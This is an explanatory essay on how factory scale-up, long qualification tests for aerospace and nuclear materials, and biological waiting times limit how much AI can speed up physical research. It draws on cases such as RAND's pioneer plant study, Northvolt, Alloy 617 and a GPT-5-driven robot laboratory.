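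Some impurities build up only over a long run. If a factory reuses 90% of its liquid in each batch, and every batch adds one unit of an impurity, the liquid contains 6.5 units after ten batches and eventually almost 10. A chemist who starts each experiment with fresh liquid never sees more than one unit.

Finally, a factory needs a high yield, meaning the share of its output that is good enough to use. Yields multiply across steps, as in the O-ring model. A production line with 20 steps that each spoil 1% of the product has a yield of 82%. If each step spoils 3%, the yield is only 54%, and the company pays for almost two units of material for every one it can sell.

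### From the bench to the full plant

Companies usually scale up in stages because mistakes are cheaper to fix in a small plant. The volumes below are the citric acid team's ranges for fermentation.

| Step | Volume | What engineers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.5–10 litres | Which organism and conditions give the most product |
| Pilot plant | 100–10,000 litres | What happens with industrial equipment, uneven mixing and bulk ingredients |
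| Demonstration plant | Varies | Whether the whole process runs reliably for months, and whether customers accept the product |
| Full plant | 20,000–2,000,000 litres | Whether ordinary shifts can reach the planned output and cost |

The names are loose, and the yeast team called 1,000 litres demonstration scale.

Many early experiments use shaken flasks, where acidity drifts, water evaporates and oxygen runs low. According to *Current advances for omics-guided process optimization of microbial manufacturing*, the results usually don't match those from a fermenter. The pilot plant then reveals problems that laboratory tests miss, including heat buildup and excessive foam, as listed by the science video publisher JoVE. The microbe may also have to survive drying, shipping and storage before a full plant can use it.

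In the yeast process, enzyme output at 100 litres peaked after seven days of production, so twenty such test runs in one fermenter would take more than four and a half months, even if software analysed every result instantly.

Bio Base Europe Pilot Plant's *From Fab to Lab* (2026), a report on microbial proteins, says scale-up often takes as much effort as developing the microbe and the process. *Closing the Loop with Gates* (2026), a review of industrial fermentation, says that for every new process that reaches 10,000 litres, dozens never get from 10 litres to 1,000. These are experts' impressions rather than careful counts. A process can also stop because the product would cost too much.

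### Forty-four process plants

RAND's *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) covers 44 chemical, oil and mineral plants that 34 companies had built in North America over about 15 years. Most of the plants used at least one step that was new to commercial production.

On average, research and development took 25 months, defining the project 14, engineering 20, construction 24 and start-up 7. Done one after another, these stages would take 90 months. If research and development took no time, the rest would still take 65 months, making the whole process only 1.38 times as fast. The real maximum speedup is probably somewhat higher, because construction usually began before engineering was finished, and the research average includes standard plants that needed no research.

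The earliest cost estimates averaged 49% of the final cost, even after adjusting for inflation, strikes, new regulations and changes in plant size. The average rose to 78% by the end of project definition and 93% by the end of engineering. Most of the error arose because the companies knew so little about their own process and site.

Many plants also produced less than planned. Companies normally planned for 85% to 95% of a plant's design capacity, but 22 of the 43 plants with production data were still below 85% in months 7 to 12. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94%, and the rest averaged 66%. Plants that handled mainly solids averaged 49%, compared with 84% for those that handled liquids and gases. Merrow and colleagues suspected that engineers understood much less about how solids behave than about liquids and gases.

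They fitted a formula to these results, shown here with rounded numbers:

output (% of capacity) = 86 − 10 × (number of new steps) + 0.33 × (% of heat and material flows known from earlier plants) − 4 × (difficulty with waste, from 0 to 5) − 18 if the plant handles solids

The formula predicts that a liquids plant with two new steps, a waste score of 2 and 70% of its flows known would reach 81% of capacity. A solids plant with the same number of new steps and the same waste score, but only 26% of its flows known, would reach 49%.

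The formula explains about 90% of the variation in output, but the team chose its four variables from a long list and tested the formula on the same plants used to choose them. The data are also more than 40 years old, and engineers now have far better simulation software. The exact numbers may not apply to a new plant, but the finding that each new step adds risk probably still does.

A slow start can hurt a plant's finances even if the plant later runs well. In one of the team's calculations, a shale-oil plant that ran at 85% of capacity throughout its life could make its target profit by selling oil at just under $40 a barrel. If it ran at 30% for three years and 90% after that, it would need to charge more than $50 a barrel.

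Merrow and colleagues found no link between the use of pilot plants and either cost overruns or output. This is weak evidence against building them, because much of the data was missing and some companies built pilots mainly for their riskiest processes, which could hide any benefit.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Technology transfer means moving a process to a new team or site. The instructions may list every temperature and flow rate but leave out the sound a pump makes before it fails. The new site may also have different water, equipment or suppliers.

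In the RAND data, plants tended to perform worse if their technology was new to the company, or if nobody had ever used it in the United States or Canada. These links don't prove that missing know-how was the cause, since such plants were often unusual in other ways. But Merrow and colleagues expected more operator errors in pioneer plants, because nobody had the experience to write good instructions.

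They also gave examples of what people say after a failure, such as "Everybody knows that stuff turns into concrete." Often somebody did know, but not the person designing the plant. RAND later studied how 19 companies handled such information, and *Industry Information Practices and the Failure to Remember* draws on that study.

AI could help by searching old reports and maintenance logs for warnings like these. It can't find a warning that nobody recorded, so companies would also have to get experienced operators to explain what they do.

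### When manufacturing delays a therapy

In July 2025 the FDA turned down UX111, a gene therapy for Sanfilippo syndrome type A. Children with this disease gradually lose their mental abilities and live to about 15 on average. Drug Discovery News reports that the problems were gaps in the manufacturing data and doubts about whether the facilities were ready, rather than safety or efficacy. The FDA (2026) approved the therapy, now called Fayuvi, on 17 September 2026, about 14 months after the rejection.

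Such delays are common, though one widely quoted figure is misleading. Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's CRLs reveal 74% of applications rejected for quality, manufacturing issues* analysed 202 FDA rejection letters from 2020 to 2024. *Technical and regulatory challenges in cell therapy products* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies the 74% to cell and gene therapies, but the letters covered drugs and biologics of all kinds. The letters also covered only products that the FDA later approved, which excludes drugs that never worked, so the figure probably overstates how often manufacturing is the main obstacle.

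For most drugs, a company can do much of the scale-up during the trials, but this is harder with cell and gene therapies. Werner (2026), in *Why Breakthrough Cell and Gene Therapies Still Fail at the Finish Line*, explains that most approvals rest on Phase 2 data, so the manufacturing process has to be almost final before Phase 2 begins. If the company changes it later, it must show that the new product is the same as the one patients received. Scale-up then moves back onto the critical path, unless the company goes to market with a poor process.

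Werner adds that the FDA approves the range of quality that patients received in the trial, even if the company proposed a wider one. A company that used only its most uniform batches in the trial may have to throw away commercial batches that fall outside that narrow range.

### Northvolt's missing gigawatt-hours

By the 2020s, lithium-ion batteries had been on sale for decades, so the Swedish company Northvolt didn't need to prove that they work. It planned to produce 16 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of cells a year at its factory in Skellefteå, enough for about 320,000 cars. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What does Northvolt’s bankruptcy mean for Europe’s battery ambitions?* reports that it never got beyond 1 GWh, about 6% of the plan. Only 7% of the plants in RAND's sample were producing less than a quarter of their capacity in months 7 to 12.

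| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | BMW cancels an order worth about $2 billion |
| September 2024 | Northvolt announces 1,600 job cuts, a quarter of its staff, and suspends the factory's expansion |
| November 2024 | It files for bankruptcy protection in the United States |
| March 2025 | It files for bankruptcy in Sweden |
| 30 June 2025 | Production stops |

Northvolt had raised more than $15 billion and owed almost $6 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in the United States, according to Chemistry World's *Northvolt bankruptcy dents European battery industry ambitions*. Craig Douglas, an investor at World Fund, told Fortune (2025) that the company kept expanding before it had its yields and production under control. He also blamed the difficulty of catching up with Chinese manufacturers, so better yields alone might not have saved it.

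Northvolt ran out of money while it was still learning to make a familiar product, though its factory was improving. The company said in March 2025 that output from its production lines had doubled since September and that yield had risen by 50%. That could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, which is still poor, or from 60% to 90%, which is much better. Reuters' *Northvolt ramped up production of quality batteries before halting operations* quotes a former executive as saying the factory had reached up to 30,000 high-quality cells a week. If each cell held half a kilowatt-hour, that would be about 0.8 GWh a year, or 5% of the planned capacity.

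### What AI can shorten

A process model uses equations or machine learning to predict how a plant will behave. Engineers call it a digital twin if they keep updating it with measurements from a particular plant. Either could save time by replacing some pilot runs.

Process models were already useful before today's AI. *Sustainable source of omega-3 eicosapentaenoic acid from metabolically engineered Yarrowia lipolytica* (2015) describes how a team fitted a model to data from its pilot fermenters and used it to predict how a yeast would perform in commercial ones. The predictions helped the team scale up successfully, but the team still needed the pilot plant to get data for the model, and limits on the commercial equipment still caused problems.

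In RAND's formula, raising the share of known flows from 26% to 69% would add about 14 percentage points to a pioneer plant's output. But RAND counted only flows known from earlier plants, and engineers building the first plant of its kind have no earlier one to learn from. An AI model can combine data from similar processes, but engineers still have to check its predictions for the new step.

Robots can test more strains by running many small fermenters at once, but each run takes as long as before, and small vessels don't have the problems of large ones. Researchers can create those problems on purpose, for instance by repeatedly cutting off the oxygen in a laboratory vessel to imitate a badly mixed tank, and then look for cells that cope. *Bioprocess scale‐up/down as integrative enabling technology* (2017) gives the example of Michalowski and colleagues, who altered the bacterium *E. coli*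 to keep the level of one of its stress signals constant.

*Closing the Loop with Gates* recommends testing for factory conditions and costs throughout strain development, before a team settles on a design. AI could be especially helpful in finding strains that tolerate poor mixing, which could prevent a failed pilot campaign. But an AI system that selects strains only for the highest output in a flask could make scale-up harder.

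Better models could also speed up engineering and start-up. Suppose AI halved the time for project definition and engineering in RAND's average project and cut start-up from seven months to four. Construction would still take 24 months, and the total would fall from 90 months to 70, a speedup of 1.29.

### Adding identical units

Some companies avoid the problem by adding more small units. A thousand 10-litre vessels hold as much as one 10,000-litre vessel, and each cools and mixes its contents as the laboratory vessel did. But together they have ten times as much wall as the large vessel, which makes them easier to cool but more expensive to build. They also need a thousand sets of valves and sensors.

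Adding units makes more sense when a large vessel wouldn't work. For example, algae that live on light grow poorly in a deep, dark tank. *Heterotrophy as a tool to overcome the long and costly autotrophic scale-up* (2019) describes a plant with eight light-driven reactors of 100 cubic metres each. The team first grew algae without light in a 5,000-litre fermenter, then used them to start all eight reactors, skipping several of the usual growing steps.

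CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's own immune cells to attack cancer, needs a separate batch for each patient, so manufacturers don't need larger vessels, but they still need enough capacity. According to *CAR-T cell manufacturing*, as of early 2023 patients with the blood cancer multiple myeloma waited one to ten months for a manufacturing slot, and a quarter died while waiting. After doctors collected the cells, manufacturing still failed for 4–7% of patients. Companies can spread production over more sites, but each site needs trained staff and certification.

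Using many copies of a small unit avoids the need to make the process work at a larger size, but the company still has to make each copy reliably and cheaply. Northvolt couldn't make enough good battery cells, even though the cells were identical units. When a company can make the copies well, improvements from the laboratory reach production much sooner. If an AI system finds a better recipe for a 10-litre vessel, a factory with a thousand of them can try it in one vessel next week. If it works and the rules allow, the factory can then use it in the rest without building a pilot plant.

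## Why do aircraft, reactors and power plants take so long to accept a new material?

A factory that can make a new alloy cheaply and reliably may wait years for its first aerospace or nuclear customer, because nobody knows how the alloy will behave after decades of use. Qualification requires evidence that nearly all parts made by a fixed process will stay strong enough through years of heat, load, corrosion or radiation. Some tests take minutes, but others take years because the damage takes years to appear.

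### Designing for the weakest parts

Two bars of the same alloy never have exactly the same strength, so engineers can't design a wing for the average strength. For large aircraft, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Material strength properties and material design values* requires enough tests to set design strengths "on a statistical basis".

Aerospace engineers use two standard values for a material's strength. At least 99% of parts are stronger than the A-basis value, and at least 90% are stronger than the B-basis value, both with 95% confidence. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Material strength properties and design values* (2010), a rule for small aircraft, required the A-basis value wherever the failure of one part would make a component structurally unsound. If other parts can take over the load, engineers can usually use the B-basis value.

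The simplest way to find an A-basis value is to break *n* samples and use the strength of the weakest. This is safe if at least one sample comes from the weakest 1% of all parts, and

chance of that = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance reaches 95% at 299 samples. A B-basis value needs only 29. Engineers can use fewer samples if they know strengths follow a bell curve, but they must then subtract a safety margin from the average strength, and this margin grows as the number of samples shrinks. The table shows the results for a hypothetical alloy with an average strength of 500 megapascals and a standard deviation of 20, both estimated from the samples.

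| Samples tested | A-basis value | B-basis value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 420 | 453 |
| 30 | 439 | 464 |
| 100 | 446 | 469 |

The alloy is the same in every row, but a designer with 100 samples can count on 6% more strength than a designer with 10, and so can make the part lighter.

These values come from small test pieces called coupons. Aircraft makers then test joints and other details, then larger pieces such as a wing panel, and finally a whole airframe, which they bend in a rig thousands of times. Each level can reveal problems that the smaller tests miss, such as a crack that starts at a bolt hole. A laboratory can break hundreds of coupons at once, but the levels mostly follow one another because makers want to know how strong a material is before they build a test wing from it.

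### When the process changes

The design values apply only to material made the same way as the samples. A new furnace or a different heat treatment can change the tiny grains inside a metal, and therefore its strength, even if its chemical composition stays the same.

Grade 91, a chromium steel for power plants, got weaker as demand for it grew. Moreno explains in *HRSG DESIGN* that it allowed boiler walls up to 40% thinner than traditional steels did. Over time, many producers began to meet only the minimum requirements for composition and heat treatment. In 2021 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), whose Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code sets the rules for such equipment, reduced the stress designers may put on the steel. At 593 °C the cut was 11.6% for steel made to a stricter recipe and 15.5% for the rest.

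3D printing is a bigger change. Conventional 316H stainless steel is already approved for reactors, but *Microstructure-Based Understanding of High-Temperature Deformation Behaviors* (2025) reports that printed and heat-treated samples failed in fewer than 200 cycles when researchers repeatedly strained them at 595 °C, holding the strain for an hour each time. That test takes about a week and can reveal such failures before the material is used in a reactor. According to 3D Printing Industry's *Argonne’s ASME submission aims to open a formal pathway for LPBF*, most printed parts in nuclear plants so far don't carry loads, so they don't need full qualification.

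### Alloy 617

Designers of high-temperature reactors have few metals to choose from. An ordinary nuclear plant runs at about 290 °C, and its designers might have 50 or 100 approved materials. Designers of hotter reactors had five, and none could be used above about 750 °C, according to World Nuclear News' *Alloy clear for use in high-temperature reactors*. Alloy 617, a mixture of nickel, chromium, cobalt and molybdenum, became the sixth and raised the limit to about 950 °C.

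| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1970s | Researchers begin extensive tests |
| 1992 | Supporters submit a draft rule to ASME, then withdraw it |
| About 2007 | The US Department of Energy begins a new programme |
| About 2016 | ASME committees begin voting |
| Autumn 2019 | ASME approves the alloy |
| January 2022 | A review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommends accepting the approval |

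The programme to get Alloy 617 approved for high-temperature nuclear plants took 12 years and cost $15 million, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *New Alloy Material Approved for Use in High-Temperature Nuclear Plants* (2020). Much of that time was spent measuring creep, the slow stretching of a metal under a steady load. Creep gets faster with heat. To measure it, a technician hangs a weight on a hot metal bar and records the bar's length until it breaks. In *Progress Report on Alloy 617 Time-Dependent Allowable Stresses*, Wright and Lillo (2015) expected some of their remaining tests to last up to seven years.

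From these tests, engineers calculate the stress that a part may carry for a given time at a given temperature. ASME uses the lowest of three figures:

- the average stress that stretches the metal by 1%
- 67% of the minimum stress that breaks it
- 80% of the minimum stress that starts "tertiary" creep, the stage in which stretching speeds up before the metal breaks

Brust, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2022) checked the evidence for the NRC in *Review of Code Cases Permitting Use of Nickel-Based Alloy 617*. The evidence included 348 measurements of how long the metal took to break, from 29 separately made batches. The longest was about 40,000 hours, or four and a half years.

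Even after all this work, the approval covers only 100,000 hours of service, or about 11 years. A reactor that runs 90% of the time for 60 years needs more than 470,000. The approval also leaves out corrosion and radiation, so each reactor company has to deal with those separately. All the creep data came from tests in air, but researchers developed the alloy for gas-cooled reactors that use helium. Brust and colleagues cite a study in which the alloy broke sooner in helium than in air.

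### How far can a short creep test go?

Nobody tests a metal for 60 years before using it. Engineers instead run some tests at higher temperatures, where creep is faster, and use a formula to convert the results. The usual one is the Larson–Miller parameter,

*P* = *T* × (*C* + log *t*)

where *T* is the temperature in kelvins, *t* is the time to failure in hours and *C* is a constant, often about 20. If two tests use the same stress, they should have the same *P*. Suppose a company wants to know whether a part will last 100,000 hours at 950 °C. With *C* = 20, a bar under the same stress at 1,000 °C should last about 10,400 hours, so 14 months of testing can stand in for 11 years.

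The conversion works only if the metal creeps in the same way at both temperatures. Over tens of thousands of hours, the small particles that strengthen a steel can grow or dissolve, and a shorter test may end before that happens. Whittaker and Wilshire (2012), in *Advanced Procedures for Long-Term Creep Data Prediction for 2.25 Chromium Steels*, report that rule-makers kept lowering the permitted strength of a series of steels with 9% to 12% chromium as the longest tests grew from 30,000 hours towards 100,000.

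ASME's guidance therefore limits how far engineers may extrapolate in time. For well-behaved alloys such as 617, predictions can extend to five times the length of the longest tests. Japan's National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS) considers anything beyond about three times unreliable, and the manager of the Alloy 617 project also gave three as ASME's limit. The choice makes a large difference to the length of the tests:

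| Service life | Longest test, 3 times | Longest test, 5 times | Longest test, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 hours (11 years) | 3.8 years | 2.3 years | 1.1 years |
| 300,000 hours (34 years) | 11.4 years | 6.8 years | 3.4 years |
| 500,000 hours (57 years) | 19 years | 11.4 years | 5.7 years |

No one has approved a factor of ten, but *Alloy 709 Code Qualification Status* (Sham, 2021) suggests that simulations could justify a larger factor if experiments confirmed how the metal changes. Helping to justify a larger factor is probably the most useful thing AI could do for creep testing, because doubling the permitted factor would save almost six years on a 500,000-hour approval, while analysing the data faster would save days or weeks.

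Whittaker and Wilshire claim to have gone much further without AI. Their equations divide the stress by the metal's ordinary breaking strength at the same temperature. They report that tests of up to 5,000 hours were enough to predict strength at 100,000 hours, a factor of 20, and the predictions for one common steel could be compared with real tests of that length. However, simple extrapolation failed for tubes of the same steel, which lasted longer at medium stresses than high-stress results suggested and broke sooner at low stresses than medium-stress results suggested. The equations therefore use different constants for each stress range, and anyone applying them to a new alloy has to find where the ranges begin and end.

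### Years inside a test reactor

Nuclear fuel has to survive radiation as well as heat. As its atoms split, the fuel swells, gives off gas and reacts with the metal tube around it. Testing fuel for a common type of commercial reactor may take more than five years of irradiation under realistic conditions, according to *Nuclear fuel irradiation testbed for nuclear security applications*. Engineers then have to cut the fuel open behind thick shielding to see how it has changed. If they change the design, they may have to repeat the test, and four rounds would take more than 20 years.

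Splitting the atoms faster would shorten each round, but it would also overheat a normal fuel rod. For a solid rod,

temperature difference between centre and surface = heat per unit of volume × radius² / (4 × thermal conductivity)

A rod half as thick can therefore produce four times as much heat per unit of volume with the same temperature difference. Five years of fission would then take 15 months. Two American test methods use this effect. MiniFuel, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, irradiates tiny samples, and FAST, at Idaho National Laboratory, uses unusually thin rods.

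Accelerated fuel qualification combines such tests with computer models. Traditionally, engineers irradiate complete fuel rods in one long test after another. In the accelerated approach, researchers measure one or two effects in each small experiment, combine the results using the models, and test complete rods mainly to check the predictions. *Integrating Advanced Modeling and Accelerated Testing for a Modernized Fuel Qualification Paradigm* sets out a plan to cut the first stages of qualification from more than 20 years to between five and seven. It also warns that accelerated tests are more realistic in some ways than in others. A thin rod, for instance, can reach the right number of fissions before slow chemical reactions have had their usual time to occur.

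The evidence so far comes from early stages. *FAST Irradiations, Postirradiation Examinations, and Modeling of U-Mo* (2025) found that a uranium-molybdenum fuel released very little gas at temperatures up to 500 °C. In *Accelerated Fuel Qualification of Fast Modular Reactor Fuel in a Thermal Reactor*, Choi, Rizk and colleagues (2026) simulated accelerated tests of a General Atomics fuel in a thermal reactor, although the fuel is meant for a fast reactor. This difference makes the model even more important. Neither result shows that a company can get a new fuel from design to approval in five years.

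### A solar panel that has to last 25 years

Perovskite solar cells are a cheaper product with a similar problem. They use a family of crystals, often containing lead and iodine, that absorb light very well. They can be added on top of ordinary silicon cells to get more power from each panel. Silicon panels commonly come with a 25-year guarantee, but companies have sold perovskite panels for only a few years, so they have to estimate from short tests whether the panels will last that long.

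Accelerated ageing means making a product wear out faster, usually with extra heat, moisture or light. If heat drives a single chemical reaction, the Arrhenius equation gives the speedup:

acceleration = exp((*E*/*k*) × (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂))

Here *T*₁ is the normal temperature and *T*₂ the test temperature, both in kelvins, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and *E* is the energy needed to start the reaction. Suppose a panel normally runs at 45 °C and the test chamber is at 85 °C:

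| Energy *E* | Acceleration | One year in the chamber represents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 electronvolts | 5 times | 5 years |
| 0.6 electronvolts | 12 times | 12 years |
| 0.8 electronvolts | 26 times | 26 years |

A company that assumes *E* is 0.8 when the true value is 0.4 would promise 26 years from a test that represents five. It can measure *E* by testing at several temperatures, but a panel can fail in more than one way. In a hot test, most of the damage may come from a reaction that hardly matters on a roof, or the test may miss a slower reaction that does matter there.

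Perovskites are especially hard to test because some of their atoms carry an electric charge and drift under light, then partly drift back in the dark. A cell tested under constant light never recovers overnight, but it also avoids the stress of repeated switching between light and dark, so the test can make it look worse or better than it would outdoors.

One standard chamber test for solar panels lasts 1,000 hours at 85 °C and 85% humidity. Even if the test ages panels 26 times faster than normal use, it represents only three years of heat. It catches badly sealed panels well, but passing it is not evidence of a 25-year life. Outdoor tests run alongside the chamber tests can show whether both cause the same kinds of damage, and a machine-learning model trained on both could help spot early signs of failure. But nobody can check the model's long-range predictions until some panels have aged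 for many years.

### What has made qualification faster

Sharing data saves companies from repeating tests. The creep data for Alloy 617 came from American and Korean laboratories, old reactor programmes and the company that developed the alloy. In aerospace, a shared database of composite materials lets a manufacturer use existing design values if a smaller set of tests shows that its own parts match. The Federal Aviation Administration wrote *Revised Requirement for Material Strength Properties and Design Values for Transport Airplanes* (2003) with European authorities and manufacturers, and similar American and European rules make it easier to use one set of tests in both markets.

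Understanding why a material is strong can also replace some testing. Brust and colleagues checked whether long heating weakens Alloy 617 using samples heated for up to 20,000 hours, a fifth of the approved life. They accepted the shorter heating times partly because the alloy gets most of its strength from atoms dissolved throughout the metal, which are less likely to change than fine particles. This kind of understanding is also why a small variation on an approved alloy is usually easier to qualify than a new one.

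For Alloy 709, a newer steel for reactors, the Department of Energy is trying to take qualification off the critical path. Sham's plan starts all the creep tests together and releases the results in stages. About four years of data would support a 100,000-hour approval, enough for a company to begin its preliminary design. Data for a 300,000-hour approval would arrive after seven years, in time for the final design, and data for 500,000 hours after 12 years, for later reactors. The tests take as long as before, but designers don't have to wait for the last one to finish. Testing does have to start with factory-made metal. Argonne National Laboratory notes that ASME requires data from at least three commercial batches, and that the first batch of Alloy 709 weighed 45,000 pounds, compared with about 500 for the laboratory version.

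A company that makes both the material and the vehicle can move faster still. SpaceX has developed alloys for its own rocket engines, so it doesn't need to convince a separate customer to try them. Unlike an airline, it can also treat its first flights as experiments, since they carry no passengers.

Simulation and machine learning have not yet replaced the long tests. In 2026 Argonne National Laboratory submitted the first draft of a rule that would allow 3D-printed parts in high-temperature reactors, as NucNet's *US facility hails ‘transformative step’ towards strengthening nuclear supply chain* reported. But Argonne's *Argonne’s advanced manufacturing proposal paves way for high-temperature, next-gen reactor components* describes machine learning as a next step, to supplement ASME's usual way of extrapolating test data. The draft also still needs approval, which could take years, as Alloy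 617 needed three years of votes.

### Is the delay mostly bureaucracy?

Some of the delay comes from the approval process. The ASME committees that voted on Alloy 617 consist largely of volunteers who meet four times a year. Voting took three years, and the approved text still contained a typographical error in an equation, which the NRC's reviewers said users should correct.

ASME also kept a rule that may not suit Alloy 617. The rule limits stress based on the start of tertiary creep, the stage when metal under load stretches faster and faster. ASME introduced it after stainless steel tubes leaked sooner than expected. In those steels, tertiary creep comes with small holes that weaken the metal. Alloy 617 enters this stage early but without many holes, and Wright and Lillo report that an ASME working group considered the limit inappropriate for it. The limit still sets the permitted stress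 at long times and high temperatures, so designers may have to make parts thicker than necessary, although the NRC's reviewers counted this as extra safety.

The creep tests themselves are much easier to defend. In June 2004, steam leaked from a high-temperature pipe in a modern Japanese power plant. According to NIMS, investigators found that both the pipe's high-chromium steel and its welds were weaker than the designers had assumed. The plant met the rules of the time, but those rules relied on an estimate of long-term strength that was too high. The authorities then re-examined the permitted stresses for similar steels. Longer tests before the plant opened would probably have exposed the problem.

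If the 12 years spent on Alloy 617 include the voting, an instant vote would have cut them to nine, a speedup of 1.33 that is worthwhile but leaves most of the time in place. Before that, about 15 years passed between the first draft rule in 1992 and the start of the new programme, mainly because the reactor projects that needed the alloy had ended. A creep test started in 1992 and left running would have reached 100,000 hours in 2003, before the new programme began.

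## Which experiments cannot be hurried?

An experiment's latency is the time it takes from start to readout. A creep test on a thousand metal bars takes as long as a test on one, and a thousand six-month mouse studies run side by side still take six months. Extra furnaces, cages and staff raise throughput but don't change latency.

According to Absci's *Unlocking differentiated biology with generative AI*, the company's laboratory can check each week how well millions of AI-designed antibodies bind, but a full round of learning, designing and testing takes at least six weeks.

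Running experiments in parallel can save time if they would otherwise run in sequence. Suppose a team has to choose a dose, a schedule and a second drug to add to the first, with ten options for each. Settling one question at a time takes 30 mouse studies in three rounds, or 18 months. Testing every combination at once takes only six months but requires 1,000 studies, and with six such choices it would require a million. The team can also test only the options it can list in advance. Often the first result suggests an experiment that nobody had thought of, which could not have started sooner.

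### How long living things take

Some waits come from biology and others from rules about how long a test must last. In the table, the biological figures are textbook values. The required test lengths come from guidelines of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which drug regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan follow. The antibody figure comes from Ryu's *Toward Accelerating the Entire Design–Make–Test Cycle with AI*. The last row is an estimate from Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, the notes to a 2026 essay by Daphne Koller of insitro.

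| Process | Usual time |
|---|---|
| The bacterium *E. coli* divides, with plenty of food | 20 minutes |
| A human cell divides in a dish | about a day |
| A mouse pregnancy | 3 weeks |
| An animal makes antibodies after an injection, and researchers find them | 1–3 months |
| Long-term toxicity study | 6 months in rodents, 9 months in other animals |
| Storage test before a company applies to sell a new drug | at least 12 months |
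| Cancer test in rodents | 2 years |
| A mouse's life | 2–3 years |
| Treating and following patients in Phases 2 and 3 | 4.5 years |

Regulators can shorten the waits they impose. Since 2022, the ICH has let companies skip the two-year rat study if other evidence already makes clear whether a drug is likely to cause cancer in people. Companies also usually run the long cancer and storage tests during the clinical trials, so these tests don't add to the total development time.

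Researchers can sometimes switch to a faster organism. Instead of injecting an animal and waiting for antibodies, they can search a large collection of ready-made antibody fragments carried by viruses that infect bacteria. Ryu says one round of searching takes two to three weeks.

### A round of drug chemistry

Each round of improving a drug candidate has four steps. Ryu collected typical times for them from AstraZeneca and other industry sources.

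| Step | Small molecules | Biologics |
|---|---|---|
| Design | hours with AI, 1–3 days without | hours to days |
| Make | 3–6 weeks, or 1–2 weeks in the best-organised laboratories | 6–12 weeks for an antibody |
| Test | 5–10 working days | 1–4 weeks |
| Analyse | 1–3 days | 1–3 days |
| Full round | 4–6 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

In Ryu's example of a 35-day round for a small molecule, design takes two days, making the compound takes 21, testing takes 10 and analysis takes two. Speeding up design 100-fold would save about two days, while doubling the speed of making and testing the compound would save more than 15.

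The reactions themselves need only a small part of the 21 days. If a compound takes five reactions and each runs overnight for 16 hours, the reactions last 80 hours, a little over three days. The chemists would spend the other 18 days or so ordering ingredients, purifying the product of each reaction, repeating failed steps and waiting for instruments.

A company can avoid some of this by choosing molecules that are easy to make. The supplier Enamine lists 78 billion molecules that may not have been made yet, but that it expects it can make from ingredients in stock using known reactions. Ryu gives typical success rates above 80% for such lists. But the best molecule may not be on the list.

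AstraZeneca wants to cut a full round to less than five days. If it succeeds, it will show that at least 30 of the 35 days in Ryu's example could be removed. Antibody rounds probably can't get that short, because living cells have to grow and produce the antibodies.

Capable, the startup that says it gets from design to data in 24 hours, saved time mainly by removing waits between steps. It has its own mouse laboratory, so it doesn't have to ship compounds elsewhere or queue for a shared facility. Getting its animal protocols approved early also avoids a wait that can last months. According to Blekhman, the company is now hiring engineers to connect robot arms and liquid-handling machines, which should reduce the waiting further.

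Researchers can find out in a day whether a compound kills cells in a dish or reaches a mouse's blood, but not whether it slows a tumour that takes weeks to grow. Some mouse models of disease give no useful result until the animals are old, so even Capable's laboratory would have to wait for the mice to age.

### What self-driving laboratories gain

In self-driving laboratories such as A-Lab, software chooses each experiment from the results so far. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed how much this choice helps. They used the

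acceleration factor = experiments the comparison method needs / experiments the software needs

to reach the same result. Across 33 published figures the median was 6, and the range was 1.3 to 100. The factor tended to be larger when the software had more things to adjust, such as several ingredients and temperatures at once.

The factor of 6 usually came from a comparison with random choice, as with the simulated catalysts. In one comparison with people, experts took 13 or 14 attempts to find the best temperature for a synthesis and the software took 10, a factor of only 1.3. That problem was easy, with one thing to adjust. In a harder problem with ten things to adjust, 50 expert chemists got better yields than the software in the first five experiments, but the software had overtaken them by the fifteenth. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists managed.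 Only 7 of the 33 figures came from running two real series of experiments. The rest came from replaying old data or from computer models.

The acceleration factor also counts experiments rather than days. Suppose random choice needs 120 experiments and software needs 20. If each takes a day and the laboratory can do one at a time, the software saves 100 days. But if each is a one-year ageing test and the laboratory has room for all 120, the random tests can all start together and finish after a year, because they don't depend on one another. The software needs results before it can choose again, so it would take 20 years if it chose one test at a time and at least two years if it chose ten at a time. It would still use 100 fewer samples, but it would take longer to reach an answer.

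Choosing experiments well therefore saves the most time when each one is quick but the laboratory can run only a few at once. Adesiji and colleagues also found that the software's advantage over random choice peaked after about 10 to 20 experiments per variable it could adjust, then shrank. The order of experiments matters less if a laboratory will test nearly everything anyway.

Continuous-flow experiments also improve throughput. Pumps push the ingredients through a narrow tube, and sensors measure what comes out. A chemist can test many mixtures by changing the pump speeds during the run, without stopping to clean and refill a flask. But if a reaction takes ten minutes, each bit of liquid still has to spend ten minutes in the tube.

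### Six rounds in six months

In 2025 OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to a robot laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells. The method uses a liquid extracted from *E. coli* that still contains the machinery for making proteins. It already avoids one biological wait, because nobody has to grow cells that carry the new gene.

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes an experiment in which GPT-5 designed mixtures, robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. After six rounds, the protein cost $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. The paper reports 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates, while OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 on 580.

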